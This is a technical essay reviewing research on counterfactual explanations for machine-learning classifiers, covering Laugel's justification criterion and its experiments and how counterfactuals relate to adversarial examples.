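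Justification is meant to let people tie an explanation to something they already know. Laugel and colleagues give the example of a doctor using a diagnostic tool, for whom an explanation based on no existing medical case would be useless and possibly dangerous. In the doctoral thesis *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"*, Laugel (2020) adds that the training data stand for what the user already trusts. If the model gets a known case right, and its prediction never changes between that case and the counterfactual, the user can extend this trust to the counterfactual.

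This argument assumes that the training labels are correct, as Laugel acknowledges. It also assumes that the model classifies connected points for similar reasons, which none of the experiments test.

Suppose a model with one feature assigns class 1 to values from 2 to 3 and from 6 to 10, and class 0 to all others. The training cases of class 1 lie at 7, 8 and 9, and the input is 1. The nearest counterfactual is 2, one unit away. It is unjustified because every path from 2 to a training case of class 1 crosses the interval between 3 and 6, where the model predicts class 0. The nearest justified counterfactual is 6, five units away from the input.

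Distance to the data would also make the point 2 suspect, since it is five units from the nearest case of its class. But if the pocket ran from 5 to 5.5, the point 5.5 would be only 1.5 units from the training case at 7, and still no path would connect them. Laugel and colleagues therefore treat connectedness and distance to the data as complementary properties in a workshop paper from the same year.

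### Chains of small steps

A computer cannot check every point on a continuous path, and a method that treats the model as a black box can only submit points and read off their classes. Laugel and colleagues therefore replace the path with a chain. A counterfactual $e$ is ε-justified by $a$ if there is a finite sequence of points $e_0, e_1, \dots, e_N$ that starts at $e$ and ends at $a$, with

$$d(e_i,e_{i+1})<\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f(e_i)=f(e)\ \text{ throughout.}$$

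The points in between are not training cases. They can be any inputs that the model places in the right class.

Whether a counterfactual counts as justified depends on the size of ε. In the one-dimensional example, the gap between the two stretches of class 1 is three units wide, so no chain can cross it with an ε of 0.5. If ε is above 3, a chain can cross the gap, and the counterfactual at 2 wrongly counts as justified. For example, an ε of 3.1 allows a chain to step from 3 straight to 6 and go on to 7.

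Laugel and colleagues look for chains using DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points into clusters. With its minimum cluster size set to two, DBSCAN puts two points in the same cluster if a chain of steps, each no longer than ε, connects them. A counterfactual is ε-justified if it shares a cluster with a suitable training case.

### Measuring the risk around an input

The first of the paper's two procedures, Local Risk Assessment, estimates how many of the possible counterfactuals around an input are unjustified. It needs the training data but no explanation method. The following steps apply it to the example.

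1. Find the nearest training case of another class that the model classifies correctly, and draw a ball around the input that just reaches it. The case is 7, so the ball has a radius of 6 and extends from −5 to 7.
2. Sample many points uniformly in the ball and keep those that the model places in the same class as the training case. They fall between 2 and 3 or between 6 and 7.
3. Cluster the kept points together with the training case. Those between 6 and 7 join its cluster and are justified. Those between 2 and 3 remain undecided, since they might connect to another training case or by a route outside the ball.
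4. Extend the search to the next training case, 8, by sampling the shell between distances 6 and 7 from the input. An undecided cluster becomes justified if the new points link it to a training case. If it gains no points, the model's region is fully enclosed and the cluster is unjustified. The cluster between 2 and 3 gains none, so the procedure stops. Otherwise it would go on to the training case at 9.

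The radius is a sensible limit because the training case it reaches is itself a justified counterfactual. If $n_J$ of the points in the original ball turn out to be justified and $n_U$ unjustified, the procedure reports two scores:

$$S_x=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n_U>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad R_x=\frac{n_U}{n_U+n_J}.$$

$S_x$ shows whether there is any risk, and $R_x$ estimates how large it is. In the example, $S_x$ is 1. The two stretches of class 1 inside the ball are each one unit long, so half the class-1 points within distance 6 are unjustified and $R_x$ is about 0.5. Because the sampling is random, Laugel and colleagues average the scores over ten runs.

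The 2019 paper and Laugel's thesis both set ε to the largest distance between any point and its nearest neighbour, but the paper uses all the sampled points and the thesis uses only the kept ones. The thesis version can miss small pockets. If only one sampled point lands between 2 and 3, its nearest kept neighbour is at least three units away, so ε rises to at least that distance and the pocket merges with the main region. Laugel recognises that a single stray point can make everything appear justified, and gives this as a reason for repeating the runs.

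The number of sampled points also matters, since a small sample can miss a pocket. Laugel increased the number for four inputs until the risk score stopped changing, and recommends choosing it this way.

The 2019 experiments used four datasets. The two small ones were iris, a textbook dataset, and half-moons, an artificial one made of two interlocking crescents of points. The two larger ones were the Boston house-price data and the recidivism data from ProPublica's investigation of software that predicts reoffending. The classifier was a random forest of 200 trees, with a support vector classifier as a check on the Boston data.

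| Dataset and classifier | Inputs with unjustified points nearby | Mean risk (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% (0.04) |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.01% (17.1) |
| Boston, forest | 63% | 16.0% (25.2) |
| Boston, support vector | 29% | 6.1% (13.6) |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 26.6% (30.8) |

Between 29% and 81% of the inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, but percentages this high could occur without the models having many pockets. An input counts as at risk if the ball around it contains even one unjustified point, and a single pocket can fall inside the balls around many inputs. The ball is also larger for inputs far from the other class, so it is more likely to include a pocket.

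The mean risk is more informative, but in every row except Iris the standard deviation exceeds the mean, which suggests that many inputs face little or no risk while a minority face a lot.

### How often explanation methods return unjustified points

A pocket near the input does no harm if the explanation method finds its counterfactual elsewhere, so the second procedure, Vulnerability Evaluation, tests the methods themselves. It selects inputs with a risk of at least 25% and uses a method to generate a counterfactual for each. It then draws a ball around the counterfactual, out to the nearest correctly classified training case of the same class, and samples and clusters as before. If the counterfactual and the training case share a cluster, the counterfactual is justified. Otherwise, the procedure extends the ball to the next such training case, and continues until it finds a connection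 or runs out of cases. For the counterfactual at 2, the ball reaches 7, then 8, then 9, but the procedure never finds a class-1 point between 3 and 6.

Laugel and colleagues tested three methods:

- Growing Spheres, their own earlier method, samples points in ever larger shells around the input until it finds one of another class.
- HCLS climbs towards the point where the model is most confident of the target class, within a fixed distance of the input.
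- LORE fits a decision tree to the model's answers around the input and reads the counterfactual off the tree. The researchers adapted it to return a point instead of a rule.

The table gives the share of counterfactuals that were justified.

| Dataset and classifier | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, forest | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston, support vector | 95% | 93% | 100% |
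| Boston, forest | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Recidivism, forest | 94% | 94% | 98% |

The shares range from 63% to 100%, so the methods do return unjustified counterfactuals when pockets are present. But these inputs are all high-risk, so the rate of unjustified counterfactuals across all inputs must be lower. For half-moons, the mean risk is 7.01%, so at most 28% of the inputs can have a risk of 25% or more, since a larger share would raise the mean. If Growing Spheres fails on a third of those, the failures affect at most about 9% of all half-moons inputs. Inputs with a lower risk would add some more.

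For each selected input, at least a quarter of the target-class points in the ball are unjustified, so picking one of them at random would fail at least 25% of the time. In 11 of the 15 combinations in the table, the method failed less often than that. Growing Spheres, which looks for the nearest change, failed on 6% of the recidivism inputs and 7% of the Boston inputs with the support vector classifier. Such a search ends in a pocket only when the pocket is closer than the main region of the class, which was apparently uncommon on these datasets.

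The thesis reports worse results for Growing Spheres. It adds two datasets, German credit records and articles from the news site Mashable, again with random forests. Growing Spheres returned justified counterfactuals for 59% of the high-risk credit inputs and 30% of the high-risk news inputs. On the recidivism data, its share was 70%, compared with 94% in the 2019 paper, and Laugel does not explain the change.

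High confidence in the target class was a poor safeguard against unjustified counterfactuals. HCLS maximises this confidence, yet only 46% of its counterfactuals on the news data were justified. The model can evidently be very confident inside a pocket that no training case supports, so a user who asks for a counterfactual with a higher predicted probability may get another unjustified one.

Laugel suggests a trade-off between staying close to the input and being justified. Averaged over five datasets, Growing Spheres has the shortest distance (0.90) and the lowest justified share (62%), LORE has the longest distance (1.46) and the highest share (91%), and HCLS is in between on both measures. The individual datasets support this less clearly. On Boston, credit and news, LORE stayed closer to the input than HCLS and was also justified more often. In the one-dimensional example, requiring a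 justified point does increase the distance fivefold, but the three methods differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish how general the trade-off is.

### The unexplained Iris figure

The Iris rows in the two tables are hard to reconcile. The first table gives a mean risk of 0.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.04, but the second reports results for Iris inputs with a risk of at least 25%. The dataset contains 150 flowers, so a 30% test set has 45. If one of those flowers had a risk of 25% and the rest had none, the mean would be 0.56%, about eleven times the published value.

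The proceedings version in the French open archive HAL does not resolve this, because Laugel and colleagues print the same 0.05 (0.04) there under the same percentage heading.

A likely explanation is that the 0.05 for Iris is a fraction that someone forgot to convert into a percentage, which would make the mean risk 5%. The thesis reports all its risks as fractions, so the 7.01% for half-moons appears there as 0.07. Readers can't confirm the Iris figure from the thesis, because its tables include a wine dataset but not Iris.

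The correction would make the two tables barely compatible. If the mean is 5% and the standard deviation across flowers is 4 percentage points, at most two of the 45 flowers could have reached 25%. The Iris row of the second table, which contains the lowest share of justified counterfactuals, would then come from repeated runs on one or two flowers. The exact number is unclear without the original scores for each flower.

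In the workshop paper, Laugel and colleagues also tested Iris without this selection. They trained a support vector classifier on a two-dimensional version of the data and generated counterfactuals for the test set. For 8 of the 45 flowers (17.8%), the counterfactual was not connected to any training case of its class.

The classifier was chosen to show the problem, with a regularisation parameter of 50 and an accuracy of 0.73. In the usual convention, such a high value lets the model follow its training data very closely. The model had created two small regions that contained no training cases, and for a flower close to them, both Growing Spheres and HCLS returned counterfactuals inside these regions. The 17.8% figure therefore shows that the fault can occur in a very simple problem, but not how often it occurs with a classifier tuned for accuracy.

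### Which classifiers leave pockets

The earlier 2019 paper used a random forest almost throughout, so pockets might have been peculiar to forests. In a follow-up study, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) found that the choice of learning algorithm has a large effect. In the thesis, which gives the detailed results, Laugel trained five kinds of classifier on six datasets and measured the share of test inputs with unjustified counterfactuals nearby. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees.

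| Dataset | Random forest | XGBoost | Nearest neighbours | Support vector machine | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 37% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine | 21% | 15% | 15% | 8% | 8% |
| Boston | 63% | 62% | 25% | 29% | 44% |
| German credit | 93% | 93% | 92% | 76% | 27% |
| News | 85% | 86% | 68% | 72% | 57% |
| Recidivism | 81% | 61% | 73% | 50% | 36% |
| Average | 63% | 54% | 46% | 39% | 29% |

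The thesis's forest and support vector figures for half-moons, Boston and recidivism match those in the 2019 paper wherever both report them. The thesis describes holding out 10% of the data for testing instead of 30%, but the exact match suggests that the figures come from the same runs and are not an independent replication.

Forests and XGBoost had the largest share of inputs at risk on average, and naive Bayes had the smallest. Laugel notes that naive Bayes also predicted less well than most of the others and expects some link between accuracy and risk. But forests and support vector machines predicted about equally well on half-moons, Boston, news and recidivism, where their areas under the ROC curve differed by no more than 0.01. The share of inputs at risk was still 13 to 37 percentage points lower for the support vector machine on all four datasets. A lender choosing between the two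 could therefore reduce the risk with almost no loss in predictive performance, at least on data like these.

Some classifiers cannot produce unjustified counterfactuals. In a single decision tree, each leaf takes its class from training cases inside it. Because a leaf is a box, a straight line can connect any point in it to one of those cases without leaving the leaf. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training case has the same property.

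A forest loses this guarantee because its decision regions are overlaps between leaves of different trees. Every leaf contains training cases, but an overlap may contain none, and the vote there can go to a class with no support nearby. This agrees with Laugel's suggestion that ensembles of weak classifiers are more prone to the problem. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada propose a remedy for forests that avoids empty overlaps by searching only the regions that contain data points. If the model correctly classifies at least one of the data points in a region, any counterfactual in that region is justified.

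Overfitting explains only part of the pattern. On the Boston data, the mean risk rose when Laugel let the forest's trees grow deeper and when he made the support vector machine fit its training data more tightly. But the single-nearest-neighbour classifier fits even the noise in its training data and has no pockets. Voting among three neighbours should reduce overfitting, yet it created pockets on the two-dimensional iris data even though the classifier's accuracy was 0.98. On the half-moons data, the risk did not clearly fall as the number of neighbours rose to ten.

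The results for the larger datasets warrant more caution than those for the smaller ones. Laugel removed all categorical features, because no continuous path leads from one occupation to another, so the credit models used only the numeric parts of an application.

The number of features also causes difficulty. The news data have 58, and about 99.8% of the volume of a 58-dimensional ball lies in the outer tenth of its radius. Nearly all of the sampled points therefore fall near the edge of the ball, far from the input, where a search for a small change starts. Even among ten thousand such points, a typical one is about a radius from its nearest neighbour, so the steps in the chains are roughly as long as the distance from the input to the nearest training case of another class. Steps this long can jump over real gaps, as in the one-dimensional example, and a sparse sample can also make a connected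 region look broken. Laugel acknowledges that the clustering may fail in high dimensions and that the number of points needed grows exponentially.

### How the result became an out-of-distribution rate

Later authors have not always reported these results accurately. Keane and colleagues wrote in their 2021 review that Laugel and colleagues had shown "out-of-distribution items" to be as high as 36% for some methods. The closest figure in the 2019 paper is 37%, the share of unjustified counterfactuals that HCLS and Growing Spheres produced on Iris.

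That figure measures whether the counterfactuals were connected to a training case, not how likely they were under the data distribution. An unjustified pocket may lie in one of the densest parts of the dataset. The two properties are more closely related when the counterfactual is compared only with training cases of its own class, since a pocket contains none of them. Even then, a counterfactual can be close to such a case but unconnected to it because of a narrow gap between them. The thesis treats out-of-distribution and unjustified counterfactuals as separate risks that sometimes overlap.

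The 36% also comes from inputs that the researchers picked because at least a quarter of their possible counterfactuals were unjustified. It is the worst result among five combinations of dataset and classifier, and it may rest on one or two flowers. It therefore doesn't show that a user of one of these methods has about a one-in-three chance of receiving a bad explanation.

A figure of 30% can mislead in a similar way, because it could come from either of two results with opposite meanings. LORE's counterfactuals on Iris were unjustified in 30% of the high-risk cases. In the thesis, 30% of Growing Spheres' counterfactuals on high-risk news inputs were justified, so 70% were not. Neither figure is an out-of-distribution rate.

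The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) avoids this error and correctly describes justified explanations as those connected to the training data by a chain of points.

### Counterfactuals that pass the test and are still poor

Logistic regression is the simplest case in which every possible counterfactual is justified, as long as the training data contain at least one correctly classified case on each side of the decision boundary. The boundary is flat, so a straight line between two points on the same side never crosses it.

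The lending model that required an income-spending gap of 2 has a boundary of this kind. If the bank's records include even one correctly accepted customer, the improbable high earner with low spending at (1, −1) is justified, and so is a customer whose income is a million standard deviations above the mean. Both are connected to the accepted customer, however far away that customer is.

An experiment in the thesis shows a similar problem when a path detours through empty space. Laugel trained a forest of three trees on the half-moons data and found a small rectangle near one input that contained no training cases of the class the forest predicted there. When he limited the depth of the trees to 10, the rectangle merged with a larger region that did contain such cases, and the risk score fell from 0.13 to zero. Laugel presents this as a benefit of reducing overfitting. But the training data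 were the same, so a counterfactual in the rectangle had no more real cases around it than before, and it became justified only because the model now predicted the same class in the space between the rectangle and those cases.

With only one feature, a gap always blocks the path, but with thousands of features there are many ways around it. The thesis cites a 2018 study by Fawzi and colleagues as evidence that the regions deep image networks assign to a class may be connected. If each class occupies one connected region, a single correctly classified training image justifies every counterfactual in that class, so the test can no longer distinguish good counterfactuals from bad ones.

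Laugel and colleagues suspected in 2019 that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, would count as justified under their definition. Laugel tested this in his thesis with 1,000 altered images of handwritten digits and a neural network with an accuracy of 0.99. For each altered image, he found the nearest correctly classified training image from the class that the network had wrongly assigned to the altered one. He then sampled 10,000 points on the straight line between the two images. For all 1,000 altered images, the network assigned every sampled point to that same class. As far as sampling can establish, every adversarial example was therefore justified.

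This experiment used one network and one attack method, but it shows that a justified counterfactual can be worthless as an explanation, because an image that still looks like a 4 to any reader can be justified by a real 9. Laugel concluded that justification does not guarantee a good counterfactual and cannot be used to detect adversarial examples.

Whether a counterfactual needs support from a training case depends on what the explanation is for. A classifier has to give answers for cases unlike any in its training data, and an answer without a connected training case may still be right. An unjustified counterfactual also accurately shows what the model does at that point. But an applicant who makes the suggested change may be refused again if the bank retrains its model and removes the pocket of unsupported approvals. An engineer checking the same model would want to find that pocket,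 and Laugel suggests that debugging may be a better use for post-hoc methods than explaining decisions to the people they affect.

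## How a counterfactual explanation differs from an adversarial example

Laugel's 1,000 adversarial examples were digits altered slightly so that a network misclassified them. They came from a method designed for such attacks, but a search for counterfactual explanations could have produced similar images, because both methods look for a small change that alters the model's output. Wachter and colleagues noticed this in 2017 and described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". The overlap is puzzling because people offer counterfactuals to explain a model but treat adversarial examples as a sign that it has gone wrong.

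Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives two good test cases for any account of the difference. In one, a bank's software refuses a loan to a woman who has entered her salary, her outstanding loans, her number of pets and other details. An ordinary counterfactual explanation would be that she would have got the loan if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan. Instead, she reports two more pets than she has, which the bank probably won't check, and the software accepts her. In the other, a postal service uses a network to read handwritten digits and pays the sender €5 for every item it misdirects. Someone scatters dots around a 0, and the network reads it as a 5.

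### One formula, different features

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. The two fields measure distance differently but solve the same kind of problem. Any difference between an explanation and an attack must then lie outside the mathematics.

Wachter and colleagues suggested two differences, and Browne and Swift reject both. The first was that research on adversarial attacks used unsuitable distance measures, which favor tiny changes spread over many pixels. But Su and colleagues showed that changing a single pixel is usually enough to make a network misclassify an image. Such a change is sparse and visible, but it explains nothing. The second difference was that adversarial images do not come from a "possible world". Browne and Swift reply that people see manipulated images all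 the time, and that adversarial images can still fool a network after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in what the altered features mean to people. An applicant knows what income is, but nobody can learn from the redness of one pixel why a network labeled an image "building". Explaining an image classifier would require meaningful features inside the network. Browne and Swift imagine a neuron that responds to hubcaps and an explanation that the label would have been "car" if this neuron had been more active. In 2020 they thought it unclear whether networks contain enough such neurons, and mentioned one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

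On this account, the two extra pets are an explanation because the number of pets is a meaningful feature, and learning that the model uses it gives the applicant a good reason to contest the refusal. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why the bank would also see the form as an attack.

The account is also right about the dots, since single pixels mean nothing to a reader. However, Freiesleben shows other counterfactuals for handwritten digits that do make sense, such as one that turns a 6 into a 5 by changing the line at the lower left. Those are changes to pixels too, so the meaning of individual features can't distinguish the cases. Browne and Swift could reply that the line has a meaning even though its pixels do not. But then the meaning belongs to the change as a whole, and Browne and Swift would need a way to tell meaningful changes from meaningless ones.

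### The true label

Freiesleben imagines a classifier that gives the right answer for every input that has one. This classifier still has counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks like a given 3, but it has no adversarial examples because it is never wrong. Freiesleben concludes that the two are different, since an adversarial example must be misclassified but a counterfactual need not be.

This shows that the concepts differ, but the algorithms may still be the same. Neither Browne and Swift's formula nor most attacks on image classifiers use the true label. Freiesleben says that these attacks cause misclassification more or less by accident. Images of different classes are usually far apart, so when a small change to an image changes the model's answer, the new answer is likely to be unreliable.

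The other difference is tolerance for distance. In Freiesleben's definitions, a counterfactual $c$ for an input $x$ is an input that

$$\text{minimises } d(c,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(c)\neq f(x),$$

and an adversarial input $a$ satisfies

$$d(a,x)<\varepsilon,\qquad f(a)\neq f(x),\qquad f(a)\neq y_{\text{true}}(a),$$

where $y_{\text{true}}(a)$ is the correct label for $a$ and the attacker chooses $\varepsilon$.

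Freiesleben requires a counterfactual explanation to make the smallest change because any unnecessary change looks like a cause. Suppose a bank's software ignores gender and would accept a rejected woman if her salary were higher. If the bank shows her an accepted man with that salary, she may think her gender counted against her. An attacker doesn't need to avoid such misunderstandings, and a slightly larger change may even work better. Freiesleben considers this difference less essential than misclassification. That is sensible because some synthetic point almost always lies closer than the nearest unlike neighbour, so strictly requiring the smallest change would exclude nearly all such neighbours.

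Later authors sometimes drop the distance condition. *Counterfactual Training* describes Freiesleben as treating adversarial examples as counterfactuals that are misclassified. Its own training method drops the misclassification condition too. It saves counterfactuals before the search finishes, while the model's confidence in the target class is still too low, and reuses them as adversarial examples.

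The image with the dots is easy to classify under Freiesleben's account. Any reader sees a 0, so the network's answer is wrong and the image is adversarial. If no smaller change would have flipped the network's answer, the image is also a counterfactual.

The pet example is harder to classify. If the bank was right to refuse the applicant, accepting her is a mistake, because two more pets do not make her a better risk, and the dishonest form is adversarial. If she would have repaid the loan, the refusal was the mistake and the software gives the right answer to the dishonest form, so the form is not adversarial by this definition. The classification would be the same if she actually bought two pets, because it depends only on the values on the form, not on how they got there.

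It is also uncertain whether a loan application has a true label. Browne and Swift distinguish predictions, which we can check against the world, from decisions on loans, jobs or bail, which they think have no truth independent of the decision. Their claim is too strong for loans, because the bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repays. But it doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and they are the ones asking for counterfactual explanations.

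Freiesleben acknowledges having no formal account of misclassification and sketches a causal one, in which an adversarial example makes a small change to causally irrelevant features that unjustly influences the prediction. This definition handles the pet example better. Owning more pets does not help anyone repay a loan, so the form with more pets is adversarial whether or not the applicant would have repaid. However, applying the definition requires knowing what causes repayment, and Freiesleben doubts that causal models are the right way to describe pixels.

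Many researchers still distinguish the two by purpose. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025), for instance, describes adversarial examples as meant to jeopardise a model and counterfactuals as meant to help understand it. Freiesleben objects that these purposes overlap. An applicant may want a counterfactual to deceive the bank, and an engineer may attack a model to understand it. If purpose distinguished the two, the form with the extra pets would be an explanation when the engineer generated it and an attack when the applicant did.

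### How close the outputs are

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) addresses a narrower question, the distance between the points that particular algorithms return. It compares the 2017 counterfactual search with two attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack. It also compares C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that searches the internal coordinates of a generative model, with NAE, an attack that does the same.

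For the 2017 search, they assume that the model's score is linear near the input, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, and that the search uses squared Euclidean distance. The input has a negative score, the decision boundary is at zero, $s$ is the score the search aims for, and $\lambda$ is the weight on distance. The changes that the methods make are then

$$\delta_{2017}=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\,w,\qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}}=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,\qquad \delta_{\text{C\&W}}=c\,w,$$

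where $c$ is a setting of the C&W attack. All three run in the direction of $w$, so the methods move along the same straight line and differ only in where they stop.

Pawelczyk and colleagues' bound on the distance between the 2017 counterfactual and the DeepFool example is

$$\|x_{2017}-x_{\text{DeepFool}}\|_p\;\le\;\left\|\left(I-\frac{ww^\top}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\right)\frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda}+I\,\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\right\|_p\,\|w\|_p,$$

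where $I$ is the identity matrix and $p$ indicates which norm measures the distance.

They add that the two points coincide exactly when $s=0$ and $\lambda$ has a certain value, but that value comes from an error in their appendix, which omits a factor of $1/\lambda$. By the formulas above, when $s=0$ the points coincide only in the limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The practical conclusion still holds because the original search gradually raises the weight on the prediction loss, which has the same effect as lowering $\lambda$ here.

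The bound can be loose. If the input's score is −2, the length of $w$ is 2, $s$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, DeepFool moves the input by 1.000 and the 2017 search moves it by 0.976. The results are 0.024 apart, but the bound is 39 with two or more features and the Euclidean norm. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the distance between the results falls to zero while the bound grows without limit. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no violations of their bounds on three datasets (Adult, the COMPAS bail data and German Credit), but a bound this loose is hard to violate.

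Their direct comparison of the outputs is more informative. For each input, they ranked the features by how each method changed them and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. The table gives the average correlations for their neural networks.

| Counterfactual method and attack | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 search and C&W | 0.93 | 0.92 |
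| 2017 search and DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 2017 search and NAE | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE and C&W | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| C-CHVAE and DeepFool | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| C-CHVAE and NAE | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A counterfactual explanation method and an adversarial attack produce the most similar outputs when both use a generative model or neither does. Whether a method was designed to explain or to attack matters much less.

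Some of this agreement comes from the set-up. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that C-CHVAE and NAE have the same objective if they share a generative model and every feature can change, and the experiments met both conditions. The match between the 2017 search and the other two attacks also depends on Euclidean distance. If a model gives one feature a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1, DeepFool changes them in the ratio 3 to 1. The 2017 search would change only the first feature if it used the $L_1$ distance that Wachter and colleagues preferred and both features were on the same scale. The results therefore do not show that sparse counterfactuals resemble these attacks.

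The results of Pawelczyk and colleagues don't conflict with Freiesleben's position, because their comparison never uses true labels. In their experiments, an "adversarial example" is whatever an attack method returns, and two methods can return the same point whether or not the model classifies it correctly. If the lending model gives weight to the number of pets, the 2017 search and DeepFool will both suggest changing that number. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested only tabular data, but the same reasoning applies to changes in the pixels of the 0 if the network is roughly linear around that image. Their account gives no way to tell a good counterfactual from an attack for either kind of data. It does show that an algorithm's name doesn't reliably indicate which of the two it has produced, and they ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models.

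Whether an altered input is a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example depends on the model as well as the algorithm. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies an attack to image networks that are robust to small perturbations. The altered images took on visible features of the predicted class, and the paper presents them as counterfactual explanations. This fits Freiesleben's criterion, since classifying an image as a snail is not an error if the image has come to look like one.

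### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

A check on likeness to the data would be enough to exclude adversarial examples if they always lay off the data manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether they do. They generated a dataset of letters, FONTS, by rotating, shearing and scaling characters from 1,000 typefaces, so they knew its manifold exactly. They then attacked a classifier in the usual way and looked for the nearest point on the manifold to each altered image. This was almost always the original image, which means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Handwritten characters gave the same result, although for these they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

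But they could also attack a classifier without leaving the manifold. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered input $\tilde{x}$ that the model misclassifies even though the original label $y$ is still the most probable one:

$$f(\tilde{x})\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x})>p(y'\mid\tilde{x})\ \text{ for every other label } y'.$$

Stutz and colleagues found such inputs by changing the settings that generate an image instead of its pixels. For datasets without known settings, they trained a separate generative model for each class, so that a change to an "A" would produce another "A". These attacks were considerably harder, but they succeeded on the letters, handwritten characters, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces. The changes were meaningful, such as a bolder stroke or a missing collar. Stutz and colleagues regard the resulting mistakes as ordinary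 generalisation errors, like those a model makes on new data.

The evidence is strongest for FONTS. A learned generative model only approximates the manifold, and Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their images, including a misshapen "A", were not strictly on it. An image's true label can also be doubtful. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) searched the settings of another known image generator and also found on-manifold errors, but many of the misclassified images were closer to the boundary between the classes than typical images are. The paper calls such errors "somewhat excusable". When people disagree about an image's label, whether the model has misclassified it is a matter of degree.

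Researchers now use almost the same procedure to produce explanations. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) say that searches over pixels tend to produce adversarial examples. They instead attack the image's representation along a learned manifold and offer the result as a counterfactual. The important difference from the 2018 attack is what the generative model can produce. If it can produce only the letter "A", any change of prediction is an error. A counterfactual method has to let the image change class, but the classifier's prediction can flip before the image does so.

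Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that staying on the manifold is not enough, because a classifier's output can have small, accidental dips and bumps along the manifold as well as away from it. A search for the smallest on-manifold change is likely to use one of these dips, which reveals little about how the classifier behaves more generally.

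To measure the problem, they trained a copy of each classifier to imitate it, starting from different random weights. The non-adversarial rate is the share of counterfactuals that flipped the copy's prediction as well, out of those that flipped the original's. They tested three earlier methods (ACE, DiME and FastDiME) and their own, SCE. All four use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to stay near the manifold. SCE also searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier to avoid the accidental dips. The table gives the non-adversarial rate for one type of network and, in brackets, the share of attempts that flipped the original's prediction.

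| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 98% (99%) | 91% (100%) | 78% (100%) | 93% (81%) |
| Blond hair | 80% (51%) | 64% (92%) | 52% (75%) | 98% (91%) |
| Smiling, with a copyright tag | 56% (34%) | 12% (89%) | 15% (58%) | 100% (94%) |
| Artificial squares | 100% (3%) | 28% (32%) | 37% (24%) | 96% (100%) |
| Tumour tissue | 29% (57%) | 45% (93%) | 60% (78%) | 100% (53%) |

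The earlier methods did well on smiles but often badly elsewhere. ACE's 100% on the squares means little, because it flipped the classifier's prediction in only 3% of attempts.

The size of SCE's lead is uncertain. SCE searches on one imitation of the classifier and Bender and colleagues score it on another, which probably favors SCE. A counterfactual that barely crosses the original classifier's decision boundary may also fail on the imitation just because the imitation's boundary is slightly different. Still, the low rates show that many on-manifold counterfactuals depend on one particular set of weights. Resemblance to the data also matters. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model's manifold projection from SCE on the squares task but kept the smoothing, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96% to 41%.

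The copyright tag shows how this rate can differ from Freiesleben's criterion. Bender and colleagues added the tag so that it correlated with smiling, and the classifier learned to use it. A copy that imitates the classifier probably relies on the tag too. If a counterfactual changes only the tag, both models' answers may flip, and the image then counts as non-adversarial even though the person's expression hasn't changed and the new answer is wrong.

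### True and false counterfactuals

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, distinguish true counterfactuals from false ones. In their example, a classifier is trained on photographs in which smiling people usually have a bolder watermark. They call a counterfactual true if it changes an unsmiling person's mouth into a smile, and false if it leaves the face alone and makes the watermark more opaque.

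A counterfactual is false if a teacher still assigns the image to its original class. The teacher can be a human expert or, in experiments, a model without the bias. This test is close to Freiesleben's test for misclassification, but Delzer and Bender don't treat "false" and "adversarial" as synonyms. They describe a typical adversarial example as an off-manifold change, often resembling noise, that reveals nothing about the concepts the model relies on. They accept that on-manifold adversarial examples also exist. The bolder watermark, by contrast, faithfully shows a flaw in the model.

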